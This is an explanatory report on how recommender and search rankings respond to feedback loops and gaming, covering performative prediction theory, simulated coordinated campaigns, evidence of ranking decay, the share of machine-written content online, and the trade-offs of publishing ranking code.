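*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a feedback loop can affect which posts succeed, even when nobody cheats. The study simulated 1,000 users of a social network for 60 days. Each feed held ten posts, posts expired after 72 hours, and users picked a post from the feed at random to react to or comment on. No post was better than any other, so differences in success came from the ranking and from chance. The table gives the results for three ranking rules.

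| Ranking rule | Current posts that reached any feed | Creators who reached any feed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.4% | 100% |
| Most reactions first | 1.8% | 50.9% |
| Liked by similar users | 99.7% | 100% |

When the feed ranked posts by reactions, a post's early reactions largely determined its later exposure. Among posts ten hours old, the rank correlation between the reactions they already had and the exposure they would still get was 0.98. The likes and dislikes behind those reactions were random, so the ranking turned noise into large and lasting differences in visibility. A few fake reactions in the first hours could presumably have determined which posts were seen most, though the researchers didn't test this.

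Another rule filled 60% of each feed with popular posts from accounts the user followed. Far more posts reached someone (74.5%), and early reactions predicted later exposure less well, with a correlation of about 0.5. But creators who already had many connections gained the most, and concentration among creators was almost as high as when posts from the whole network competed on popularity.

The method based on similar users' likes probably wouldn't do as well on a real platform. Morini and colleagues point out that it had no lasting popularity to learn from, because reactions were random and posts soon expired. Studies using real records have found that this method can favour popular items too.

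### When predictions change the data

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the choice of model does not change the data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the performative prediction framework, which drops this assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain it in *Performative Prediction* with the example of a recommended video. If a model predicts that a visitor will like the video, the platform displays it prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Other predictions make themselves false, as when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it.

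In the framework, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the platform uses that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, usually a measure of its prediction errors, on data D. There are then two ways for a model to count as best:

- A stable model θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models. It is the best model for the data that it produces itself.
- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). Each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce if the platform used it.

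Retraining looks for a stable model. The platform collects data under its current model θ_k and then fits the next one to them:

θ_(k+1) = arg min Risk(θ, D(θ_k))

If retraining returns the same model, the model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always gets there, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β is a maximum for how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. The theorem needs all three properties, and retraining may never settle if one is missing.

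Suppose a video would get a click rate of 2% with no promotion, and each percentage point of predicted click rate moves it to a position that adds half a point to its actual rate. If the prediction is θ, the actual rate is 2% + 0.5θ. For squared prediction error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5. A model that starts by predicting 2% observes 3%, retrains to predict 3%, observes 3.5%, and so on towards 4%. If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the condition would fail and the prediction would climb until something else stopped it.

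The same condition determines whether the effect of a temporary attack wears off. If fake clicks push the prediction up to 6% and then stop, the next rounds of retraining bring it to 5%, 4.5%, 4.25% and back towards 4%, provided that each round uses only new data. When ε is below γ/β, there is only one stable model, so retraining leads to the same ranking whatever the attacker did at the start. A temporary attack can have a lasting effect when items are ranked by total clicks, because whichever of X and Y is on top collects the clicks that keep it there.

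### Why real rankings may not settle

Real systems often fail the condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumptions about limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". One reason is that many decisions depend on thresholds. If a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a certain level, a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the patient. A single slot works the same way. In the example with X and Y, a small change in one estimate takes Y from no views a day to 1,000.

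When behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no stable model. If drivers avoid a road whenever it is forecast to be busy and crowd onto it whenever it is forecast to be quiet, both forecasts are wrong. Even when a stable model exists, there may be no efficient way to find it if the model strongly influences the data.

Missing data cause a separate problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study models that learn outcomes only for some cases, much as a ranking learns about an item only if people see it. They show that retraining on the observed cases alone can send the process in the wrong direction and remove the guarantee that it will settle on a stable model. They propose training against the worst case among plausible values for the missing outcomes, which keeps the result within a known distance of the true stable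 model.

The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. A running total of clicks breaks this assumption because it includes clicks made under earlier models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model the platform has used. It shows that, for a broad class of learning methods, no single fixed model would have done better on average than the sequence of models the method produces, when both are tested on the same data. But that sequence helped cause the data, and a different ranking might have led to much better data.

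Two other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can settle despite strong feedback if there is even a small signal that the model can't influence and the platform limits or rescales the model suitably. Farina and Perdomo show that a platform can always reach stability by choosing at random among several models, however the models affect behaviour. Their method needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones, which matters because even a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

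That number of deployments still grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings in the model, and the proof requires a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys where training can get stuck. Large neural networks like those behind current feeds have millions of settings or more, and their losses aren't convex, so the result is more useful for showing what is possible in principle than for running such a feed.

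### Why a stable ranking can be bad for users

In the video example, the stable model correctly predicts a 4% click rate, but half of the clicks come from the position the video was given because of that prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the data at a stable point don't refute the model, and they compare this to an echo chamber. The platform would have to try another ranking to find out whether it would do better.

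*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can even be the worst one available. Its abstract example can describe a music service that decides how much jazz to play. Let θ be the amount of jazz, from 0 to 1, and let z = 0.75θ be listeners' taste for it, which grows as they hear more. The benefit of playing jazz is θz, and the loss from taking time away from other music is θ²/2.

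If the service starts at θ = 1, taste is 0.75. The service then retrains with that taste held fixed and sets θ to the amount with the highest net benefit, which is 0.75.

| Situation | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Before retraining: θ = 1, taste 0.75 | 0.250 |
| What the data promise: θ = 0.75, taste 0.75 | 0.281 |
| What happens: θ = 0.75, taste falls to 0.5625 | 0.141 |

Retraining looked like an improvement but nearly halved the benefit. The next round cuts jazz again for the same reason, and repeated retraining moves towards a point where there is no jazz and no taste for it. That point is stable, and its net benefit of zero is the lowest possible. The best choice was θ = 1, where the service began. The example meets the condition for retraining to settle, because ε, at 0.75, is less than γ/β, which is 1. In examples of this form, the stable point is the worst one whenever ε is more than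 half of γ/β.

An optimal model avoids this trap, but it isn't necessarily good for users. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a platform can lower its losses by learning what people want or by steering them towards behaviour that suits its objective. If the objective is accurate prediction, for instance, a feed could improve its score by making people's habits narrower and easier to predict. Stability and optimality both depend on a loss the platform has chosen and don't measure value, so a ranking trained to predict angry replies could satisfy both definitions.

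### A coordinated campaign in a simulated loop

The CoSimRec simulation by Li and colleagues puts an attacker inside such a loop. In each of its 30 rounds, the attacker's coordinated accounts interact with the promoted items, and the recommender updates. Every real user then gets a list of ten items, the simulation draws their reactions at random from set probabilities, and the recommender updates again. The researchers ran each case ten times and compared the promoted items' exposure with that in matching runs without the coordinated accounts.

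The largest gain was 47 percentage points, under popularity ranking on music data from LastFM. It came from a campaign of 1,120 fake interactions, so each one brought as many as 25 extra appearances in front of real users. This gives some idea of how much a popularity ranking can multiply fake activity, at least in a very small setting.

On the music data, promoted items gained 26 percentage points under one recommender and 1.5 under another, though both learn hidden patterns of taste from the same records. The two differ in how they treat items that a user hasn't interacted with. A platform therefore can't assume that a type of recommender is safe just because a similar type did well.

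In the LightGCN test with nine films, exposure rose in all 45 runs at 25% fake profiles, whether the film had been obscure or popular. At 30% the gain was slightly smaller, so adding more profiles no longer helped. These results come from one way of building fake profiles and one retraining schedule, with five runs per film.

Li and colleagues also tried changing the ranking to limit the campaign. They tested each change on two types of ranking and three datasets:

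| Change to the ranking | Effect on promoted items' exposure |
|---|---|
| Penalise items with synchronised activity | Fell in all six settings |
| Give popularity less weight | Varied widely |
| Penalise items with very similar content | Rose slightly on average |
| Make each list more varied | Rose slightly on average |
| Penalise items with low credibility | Fell by over 98% in several settings |
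| Combine all of these | Fell by over 98% in several settings |

The credibility penalty did so well because the simulation more or less supplied it with the list of items the campaign was promoting. No platform has that information. The penalty on synchronised activity uses the timing of reactions, which a platform could observe, but the simulation measured it without error. In practice, that penalty would also penalise fans and civic campaigns. Increasing variety failed because it changed which other items appeared in a list without lowering the promoted items' scores.

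The simulation has limits besides its size. Its more intensive campaign had more interactions and tighter timing than the milder one, so comparing the two can't show how much coordination itself added. The simulated reactions also weren't based on measured behaviour. When the researchers replaced them with a model fitted to real clicks on news, the gain in exposure rose from 8.5 to 10.2 points, which suggests the result doesn't depend heavily on the invented reactions. But that model was only moderately better than chance at predicting clicks, and the researchers had no equivalent for films or music.

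The study also doesn't answer the question raised by X and Y. Coordinated accounts can act in every round, so the results don't show whether promoted items would keep their exposure after the campaign ended.

### Evidence from live systems

Field studies suggest that items usually lose what they gain from fake engagement. Bought reviews on Amazon and fake stars on GitHub both had only short-lived benefits. These cases look more like the ranking by click rate, where real reactions eventually dilute the fake ones, than the ranking by total clicks, where the win is permanent. The studies don't rule out lasting harm to competitors, because neither followed the products or projects that nobody saw.

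*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, reports tests of ways to get new and unfamiliar music onto YouTube Music's homepage. The app's ranking model trains continuously on the past four weeks of behaviour, so familiar songs rank highly, get played and rank highly again. Each test ran for about two weeks and reached millions of daily visitors. The table shows only the statistically significant changes in engagement.

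| Change | 1-day new releases | 7-day new releases | Music new to the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost recent releases after scoring | – | – | – |
| Correct the training for screen position | – | −3.4% | +4.7% |
| Boost items with uncertain predictions | +7.8% | +3.3% | – |

Boosting recent releases put many more of them on people's screens for the first few days, but the number then fell sharply and returned to normal within days. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that the model retrained on the extra views, which had brought few clicks, and that the homepage also has rules for demoting items that people keep ignoring. The rules may have mattered more than the retraining, since they act faster and only part of the audience got the boost. Either way, exposure that didn't lead to engagement soon disappeared, much as item X lost its slot. Fake clicks are harder to correct this way because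 they supply the missing engagement.

The position correction dealt with a different part of the loop, the extra clicks that items get for being near the top of a screen. The researchers had the model estimate this effect during training and left it out when ranking. The least-shown fifth of items gained 9.2% more views. New releases didn't benefit, because removing an unfair advantage from popular songs provides no evidence about songs that few people have heard.

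Boosting uncertain items helps collect that evidence, and it helped new releases most, but this doesn't fully explain the gain. Training the model to estimate its uncertainty raised engagement with one-day releases by 5.3% even when the ranking didn't use the estimates, and the researchers don't know why. The boost itself may therefore account for only about a third of the 7.8% gain.

Feedback also makes it hard to test a new ranking. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) report that a new format for preview pictures on the gaming platform Roblox had no significant effect in tests on some of the users but a positive one after launch, in both phases of its release. Changes to the ranking formula there had small benefits in tests and consistently larger ones afterwards. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators began making pictures to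 suit the new format only once it had launched, and that a new ranking is at a disadvantage while it learns from data that the old one shaped. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the bias from such shared data "symbiosis bias".

The Roblox evidence is thin because Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other things may have changed between the tests and the launches. They expect the bias to favour the existing ranking in most cases. With gaming, it could easily favour the new ranking instead, since a formula that is easy to game may do well in a small test and get worse once creators adapt to it.

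## What ranking decay is and how to measure it

Ranking decay is a decline over time in how well a ranking orders items by value. Measuring it requires a stated baseline, such as the same ranking a year earlier or a simpler ranking of the same items.

Suppose people complain that a search for kettle reviews used to bring up careful tests and now brings up thin lists of products. If the careful tests still exist but have sunk to the third page, the ranking has decayed. But people could have the same complaint for other reasons:

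- The supply may be worse. If the sites that tested kettles have closed, a thin list may be the best page left, and the search engine is right to put it first.
- Tastes may have changed. People who once read long tests may now want a two-minute video, and so like the same results less.
- The company may have changed its aim, for instance by giving the top places to shops that bring it more revenue. Buyers get a worse order, but nobody has tricked the ranking, and catching more spam wouldn't help.
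- People may be comparing an ordinary search today with the best ones they remember.

Several of these can be true at once. Gaming can also damage the supply of good pages, since careful reviewers who lose their readers to thin lists may stop writing reviews. The ranking could then look accurate again because few good pages would be left for it to misplace.

### How much gaming it takes to spoil the order

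In the simplest model, an item's score S is its value V plus whatever its creator has added by gaming, G. If gaming is independent of value, so that good items are as likely to have a lot of it as bad ones, the correlation between score and value is

corr(S, V) = σV / √(σV² + σG²)

where σV and σG are the standard deviations of value and gaming, meaning how much each varies from item to item. The correlation is 1 if gaming doesn't vary, 0.71 if it varies as much as value, and 0.45 if it varies twice as much. When value and gaming follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.71 means that the score puts three out of four randomly chosen pairs of items in the right order. At 0.45 it gets about 65% of pairs right, and tossing a coin would get 50%.

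Gaming lowers the correlation only when some creators do it more than others. If every creator adds ten points, the order stays perfect, though they have all wasted their effort, like the families in the school admissions example who bought books they didn't need. A trick may therefore distort the order most while only some creators use it. The correlation can also fall without any increase in gaming if items become more alike in value, because the same amount of gaming is then enough to reorder them.

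Gaming and value often aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between them, the formula becomes

corr(S, V) = (σV + ρσG) / √(σV² + σG² + 2ρσVσG)

| Variation in gaming | ρ = −0.5 (worse items game more) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 (better items game more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of value | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Equal to that of value | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Twice that of value | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

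The Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews mostly sold low-quality products, which corresponds to the ρ = −0.5 column. The clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues is closer to the ρ = 0.5 column, so its ranking matches quality fairly well, even though the items with the most engagement give users no benefit. The same ranking could therefore look good in a study that asked people to rate quality and terrible in one that measured overall benefit.

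### Web search

Web search has the longest history of gaming. Google's early ranking relied heavily on PageRank, which scores a site by how many sites link to it and how important those sites are. People responded by building link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to one another or to paying customers. Others built content farms, which publish cheaply made pages in bulk to match common searches. Google changed its ranking to demote content farms in 2011 and sites that used link schemes in 2012. These changes show that Google saw a problem, but they don't show whether its results were better or worse than before.

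Both kinds of farm still exist. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes 32 nearly identical blogs that carry links for SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. It also describes 18 sites that collect advertising money through one account. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author. Together they have more than 290,000 posts.

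Fortune (2024) put the search engine optimisation business at $76 billion in 2023. That figure includes legitimate work, such as writing clearer page titles, so it is an upper limit on what the business earned from gaming.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of whether search has decayed, in *Is Google Getting Worse?* They wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They collected results once in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses a simple text-matching formula on a fixed collection of popular web pages.

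Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. The researchers used these links as a sign that a page was written to make money.

| Where the pages came from | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| The whole web collection | 2.35% |

The last row makes the search engines look worse than they are, because most web pages have nothing to do with products. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, since it received the same searches. But it found fewer reviews (39% of its results, against 54% for Google and 59% for the other two), and affiliate links usually appear in reviews. The commercial engines therefore returned more affiliate pages partly because their results matched the request better.

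Pages near the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording than pages further down. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99 across the 20 positions, but individual pages varied so much that the number of links on a page was a poor predictor of its position.

Bevendorff and colleagues found that affiliate pages lost ground in Google's results after updates and slowly regained it between them, a pattern they compare to breathing. After the updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from the results, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped sharply. Updates in February and April 2023 had smaller effects. On Bing, the number of links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against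 spam or had benefited from Google's updates. The wording of pages became steadily more repetitive on all three engines, so the supply of pages may have been getting worse.

Google had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning, though news coverage made the result sound simpler, as in 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. The study is good evidence that spam returns after each update, which fits a cycle of decay and repair. It doesn't establish a long decline, because it covers only one year and nobody rated how helpful the results were. An affiliate link is also an imperfect sign of low value, since honest product testers earn commissions too.

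### YouTube and Facebook

YouTube's system for suggesting videos used to aim for views. YouTube said this rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching, so it changed the system to favour watch time (YouTube, September 2012). When it extended the change to search, it summed up the results of its experiments as "less clicking, more watching".

YouTube was admitting that views had been a poor guide to value, but it didn't say they had become a worse guide over time, which is what decay would mean. The experiments also used the new target to judge the new ranking. A ranking that favours watch time should increase watch time whether or not people are better off, and it gives creators a reason to make videos longer than they need to be. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on new metrics again and that its executives had begun to talk about rewarding "responsibility".

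In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations among friends and family. It gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Facebook's researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and political parties in Europe had told the company that they were posting more negative material because it now did better. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

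Of these histories, Facebook's comes closest to showing decay through gaming, because some creators told the company what they had changed and why. But their statements don't measure how far the ranking moved away from value. The new weights could also have made the feed angrier on the first day, before anyone adapted to them.

An angrier feed may match what people want as well as a calmer one does. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts such as clickbait, which tend to drive users away, from partisan or offensive posts, which usually attract them. But the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found evidence that the angrier feed is a worse match, at least for political tweets.

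### What happened to Digg

New owners rebuilt Digg, a link-sharing site founded in 2004, as a competitor to Reddit. The new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026) and closed on 13 March (Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) reproduces parts of the announcement).

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem" in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Spammers had noticed straight away that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so they were probably using Digg to game Google's ranking. The Verge (2026) quotes him as saying that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Swipefile's *Digg.com re-launched, then closed down bc of AI spam* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Mezzell wrote that a community platform loses its foundation when it can't trust its votes and comments.

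Digg also gave other reasons. In a post on X quoted by Daily Dot, the company said it hadn't found "the right product-market fit yet". The Daily Perspective's *Digg's Brief Relaunch Exposes a Troubling Truth About Today's Internet* (2026) covers the difficulty of competing with established sites. A user writing on Set Side B agreed that bots had been a problem but disputed the company's account of them, and pointed out that Digg itself had used AI for moderation and summaries. Perez reports in *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed* that the site has since returned as an AI-powered news aggregator.

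Bots reached Digg quickly and in large numbers. But the company's statement doesn't include an estimate of how many votes were fake or how much they changed the order of posts, and neither can be worked out from the number of banned accounts. Digg was also open so briefly, and attacked so early, that it never had a clean period to use as a baseline. It is a better example of how fake engagement can ruin a new site than of how an established ranking decays.

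### How much machine-made content people see

Machine-made text matters for decay because it makes content farms far cheaper to run, though such text isn't necessarily bad or published to game a ranking. A ranking might fail to rank the farms' pages low. To find out whether it does, researchers need to know how common machine-made text is both among all the pages it could show and among the pages people see.

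*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the supply of AI-written text using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, studied articles, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) and The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) report its results. He and Govindan counted the websites where most of the informational text was machine-written.

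The largest counts for social media come from GPTZero and Pangram, two companies that sell AI detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) and *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) analysed posts that people scanned with the companies' browser extensions.

| What the researchers counted | Share machine-made | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
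| English web pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English web pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Newly published articles, 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% | Axios |
| Articles in Google results, 2025 | 14% | The Star |
| Websites archived January to July 2026 | 20.9% | He and Govindan |
| Websites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | 13.6% | He and Govindan |
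| Posts on five social platforms, July to October 2026 | 18% | Cui |
| Posts of over 50 words on five platforms, April to July 2026 | 13.8% | Spero |

The first two rows differ widely even though both studies used the same archive and, in part, the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also estimated how often their detectors miss machine-made text or wrongly flag human writing, corrected for both errors, and weighted their sample to represent the whole archive. Their figure includes pages that AI edited but did not write.

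Machine-made text probably makes up a smaller share of what people see than of the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, but on 11.6% of pages from the best-linked sites, which search engines tend to favour. The share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Graphite found that machine-made articles make up about half of new articles but only 14% of those in Google's results. This gap doesn't establish that Google filters out most machine-made articles, because its results also include articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite also found that machine-made articles rank lower when they do appear, which is better evidence that the ranking makes a difference.

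Bing ranks machine-written sites only slightly lower than others. In a study by He and Govindan, 43.8% of 10,000 how-to searches returned at least one machine-written site in the top ten results. The median position was 12th for machine-written sites and 11th for the rest. The researchers didn't check whether the machine-written sites were worse, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

The dates of the samples matter too. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier version of the same project, found that machine-written sites were more than twice as common in search results as in a random sample of the web (9.84% against 4.30%), and suggested that search was making them more prominent. The 2026 version found a similar gap but attributed it to timing. All the searches took place in 2025, while the random sample went back to 2020, when hardly any such sites existed.

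Detectors also get worse as language models improve. He and Govindan's method wrongly flags only 0.12% of human-written sites, but it missed all 67 sites they made in September 2026 with a commercial AI website builder. In their data, the machine-written share of new sites peaked at 25% in early 2025 and then dipped, and they suspect the detector was missing text from newer models. A platform relying on an outdated detector could therefore wrongly conclude that its feed was improving.

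Cui reports that GPTZero flagged 42% of posts on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% each on Reddit and YouTube. People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds, and both companies benefit when the problem looks serious.

The mix of posts also affects the overall percentages. On Reddit, Spero found that AI had written 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion but hardly any replies. Because replies made up 72% of the Reddit sample, the overall figure was 4.4%. If people started to scroll past more replies, that figure would fall even if neither what people wrote nor how Reddit ranked it changed.

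Counts of this kind can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of supply. The Decoder describes a test in which the video company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. Kapwing acknowledged that only Google could say whether the algorithm favoured such videos or people were uploading a lot of them. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that platforms have also begun to limit AI content. A falling share of AI videos might therefore reflect new rules rather than a better ranking formula.

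Ranking by engagement may do little to push machine-written text down. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found that machine-written text was rare overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. It got about as many votes as human writing, and in a few cases more. The study counted only long texts that the detector flagged with very high confidence, so it will have missed a good deal of machine-written text.

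### Telling the causes apart

To tell ranking decay from a decline in the quality of the available pages, researchers have to rate the pages a ranking passed over as well as the ones it put first. In an invented example, a fixed set of searches matches 100 pages in each of two years. Experts rate all the pages out of 10 without being told which year they come from.

| Average rating | 2020 | 2026 |
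|---|---|---|
| All 100 pages | 5 | 4 |
| Top ten results | 8 | 6 |
| Gain from the ranking | 3 | 2 |

The top ten results are 2 points worse. One point comes from the supply, because the average page is a point worse. The other comes from decay, because the ranking is now worse at picking out good pages. If the ratings vary as much as before, the correlation between score and value has fallen by roughly a third.

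If the same experts rate saved results from both years by the same standard, neither changed tastes nor nostalgia can explain a difference in their ratings. Bevendorff and colleagues archived the pages they collected, so experts could still rate results from 2022 alongside today's. Experts may value different things than users do, which is a reason to survey users as well. It is best to ask users about particular items, as Milli and colleagues did, because answers to a general question about satisfaction would also depend on the supply of items and on users' moods and memories.

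User complaints are a poor substitute for random sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses random samples of what people were shown to estimate how much of it broke the platform's rules. The estimates were only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports.

Fixed searches are harder to use on personalised feeds, because each feed depends on what its owner has done before. A user who engages with AI images, for example, will get more of them. For this reason, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) studied search results on TikTok and Instagram.

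A platform can avoid the problem with a holdout group, a random set of users who keep a different ranking, such as a chronological feed. Both groups use the platform at the same time, so differences between them come from the ranking rather than the season or the news. Outside researchers can make a similar comparison with the amplification ratio, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses to compare algorithmic and chronological feeds. If clickbait makes up 15% of the algorithmic feed and 10% of the chronological one, the ratio is 1.5. If the shares rise to 30% and 20% a year later, the ratio is still 1.5, which suggests that the supply of clickbait has grown but the ranking amplifies it as much as before.

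Holdout groups have a weakness when creators adapt. If a platform replaces its formula but keeps a few users on the old one, creators will stop gaming the old formula because hardly anyone sees its results. The old formula may then look better than it did when everyone used it. A holdout group with a chronological feed only partly avoids this problem, since creators can game that feed too by posting more often.

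Comparing a ranking with a second system that searches the same web can show whether better pages were available. Xu and Iqbal (2026) ran 55,393 searches over 40 days for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and looked at the sources cited in the AI-written answers above Google's results. The cited sites were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, and nearly 30% of them weren't on that page at all. Google's ordinary ranking had therefore left some credible sites off the first page that its other system found. However, a credible site doesn't always have the most useful page, and 40 days is too short to show decay.

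A change in the company's aim is harder for outsiders to identify. It would probably appear as a sudden shift on the day the company changed its formula, whereas creators would take weeks or months to adapt. The company's internal records could settle the question, as Haugen's documents partly did for Facebook.

Even if careful measurement shows that a ranking's order matches value less closely than before, gaming may not be the cause, because the platform may have made its own model worse. One way to check is to compare searches where a high position earns money, such as "best headphones", with searches where it earns very little, such as the dates of a king's reign. If only the first kind got worse, gaming would be the more likely cause. Bevendorff and colleagues searched only for product reviews, which they considered especially vulnerable, so their data can't be used for this comparison.

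## Does publishing a ranking system make it easier to game?

Platforms often keep parts of their ranking systems secret to make gaming harder. Twitter gave this reason in 2023 for holding back most of the code for training its safety classifiers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. X gave it again in August 2026 for withholding the instructions for a spam detector. The argument for secrecy has three premises:

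- People need to know how a ranking works before they can game it.
- Publishing the ranking gives them knowledge they wouldn't otherwise have.
- The extra gaming does more harm than public scrutiny does good.

Whether these premises hold depends on what the platform publishes and on how much people can find out without its help.

### Five things a platform can publish

| What the platform publishes | Example | Use to someone gaming the ranking | Use to the public |
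|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | The feed should show posts that people are glad to have seen | Very little | Gives a standard for judging the platform |
| Signals | Likes, replies and copied links count | Shows which reactions to seek | Shows what the platform ignores |
| Weights | A copied link has a weight of 20, a like 0.5 | Shows which reactions to seek first | Shows what the platform has chosen to reward |
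| Code | The steps that filter, score and reorder posts | May show which checks exist and what they skip | Can reveal special treatment |
| Trained model | The network that predicts each viewer's reactions | Could test drafts before posting | Could help explain why a post ranked where it did |

A platform can publish any of these without the others. Twitter stored its 2023 weights separately from its code because it changed them often. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, thinks platforms should always disclose their signals and definition of engagement, which they can do without releasing any code.

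Code reveals less than its length suggests. Narayanan points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The trained model would reveal much more, but companies generally can't release it without exposing users' private behaviour. It would also be the most useful item in the table for gaming, because someone with the model and some viewers' histories could test thousands of drafts without posting any. X's repository includes only a small version of its model, about three gigabytes, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026). Nobody outside X knows how closely the small model's predictions match those of the larger model in use.

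Spam-detection code is a special case. An honest musician can benefit from knowing that replies count toward ranking, but knowing the exact wording that triggers a spam filter mainly helps spammers and the smaller number of people the filter flags by mistake.

### How much people learn without publication

Some gaming requires almost no knowledge of the ranking. Amazon sellers bought five-star reviews without knowing Amazon's formula, because any sensible product ranking would favour products with good reviews. Exact weights matter more to someone choosing between tactics, such as asking readers to like a post or asking them to copy its link.

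People can also learn how a ranking system works by experiment, though this is much easier for large operators. Suppose that ending a post with a question raises its views by 20%, and that the standard deviation of views per post equals the average. A creator would need about 390 posts with a question and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Someone who posts once a day would need a little over two years, and the platform would probably have changed its weights by then. An operator with 800 similar accounts could run the test in a day. Secrecy therefore does more to keep ordinary creators uninformed than to stop organised spammers like the scam network on Threads.

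Creators who can't run such tests rely on their own experience and on what others tell them. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews research on what they do as a result. Some creators believe rankings favour provocative posts, so they make clickbait. Others ask viewers to comment, add popular hashtags, or leave toxic comments in place because they think the comments help.

Shim and Jhaver then surveyed 584 creators about hateful comments. Participants imagined a post with about 100 comments, ten of which subtly belittled some part of their identity, such as their race or religion. They rated how much each of three responses would help, on a scale from 1 to 7.

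| Expected benefit | Deleting | Replying | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety | 5.03 | 3.66 | 4.65 |
| Public image | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Reach through the algorithm | 4.05 | 4.58 | 4.23 |

Creators expected replying to help their reach the most, and they tended to think that such comments help a post slightly. Safety and public image significantly predicted which response they said they would choose, but these beliefs about reach did not.

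This suggests that creators don't act on everything they believe about a ranking. They may still act on such beliefs when they write headlines, where their emotional safety is rarely at stake. The creators were also describing what they would do in an imagined case, and many may not have held a firm view, since their average ratings for reach were close to the middle of the scale.

### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

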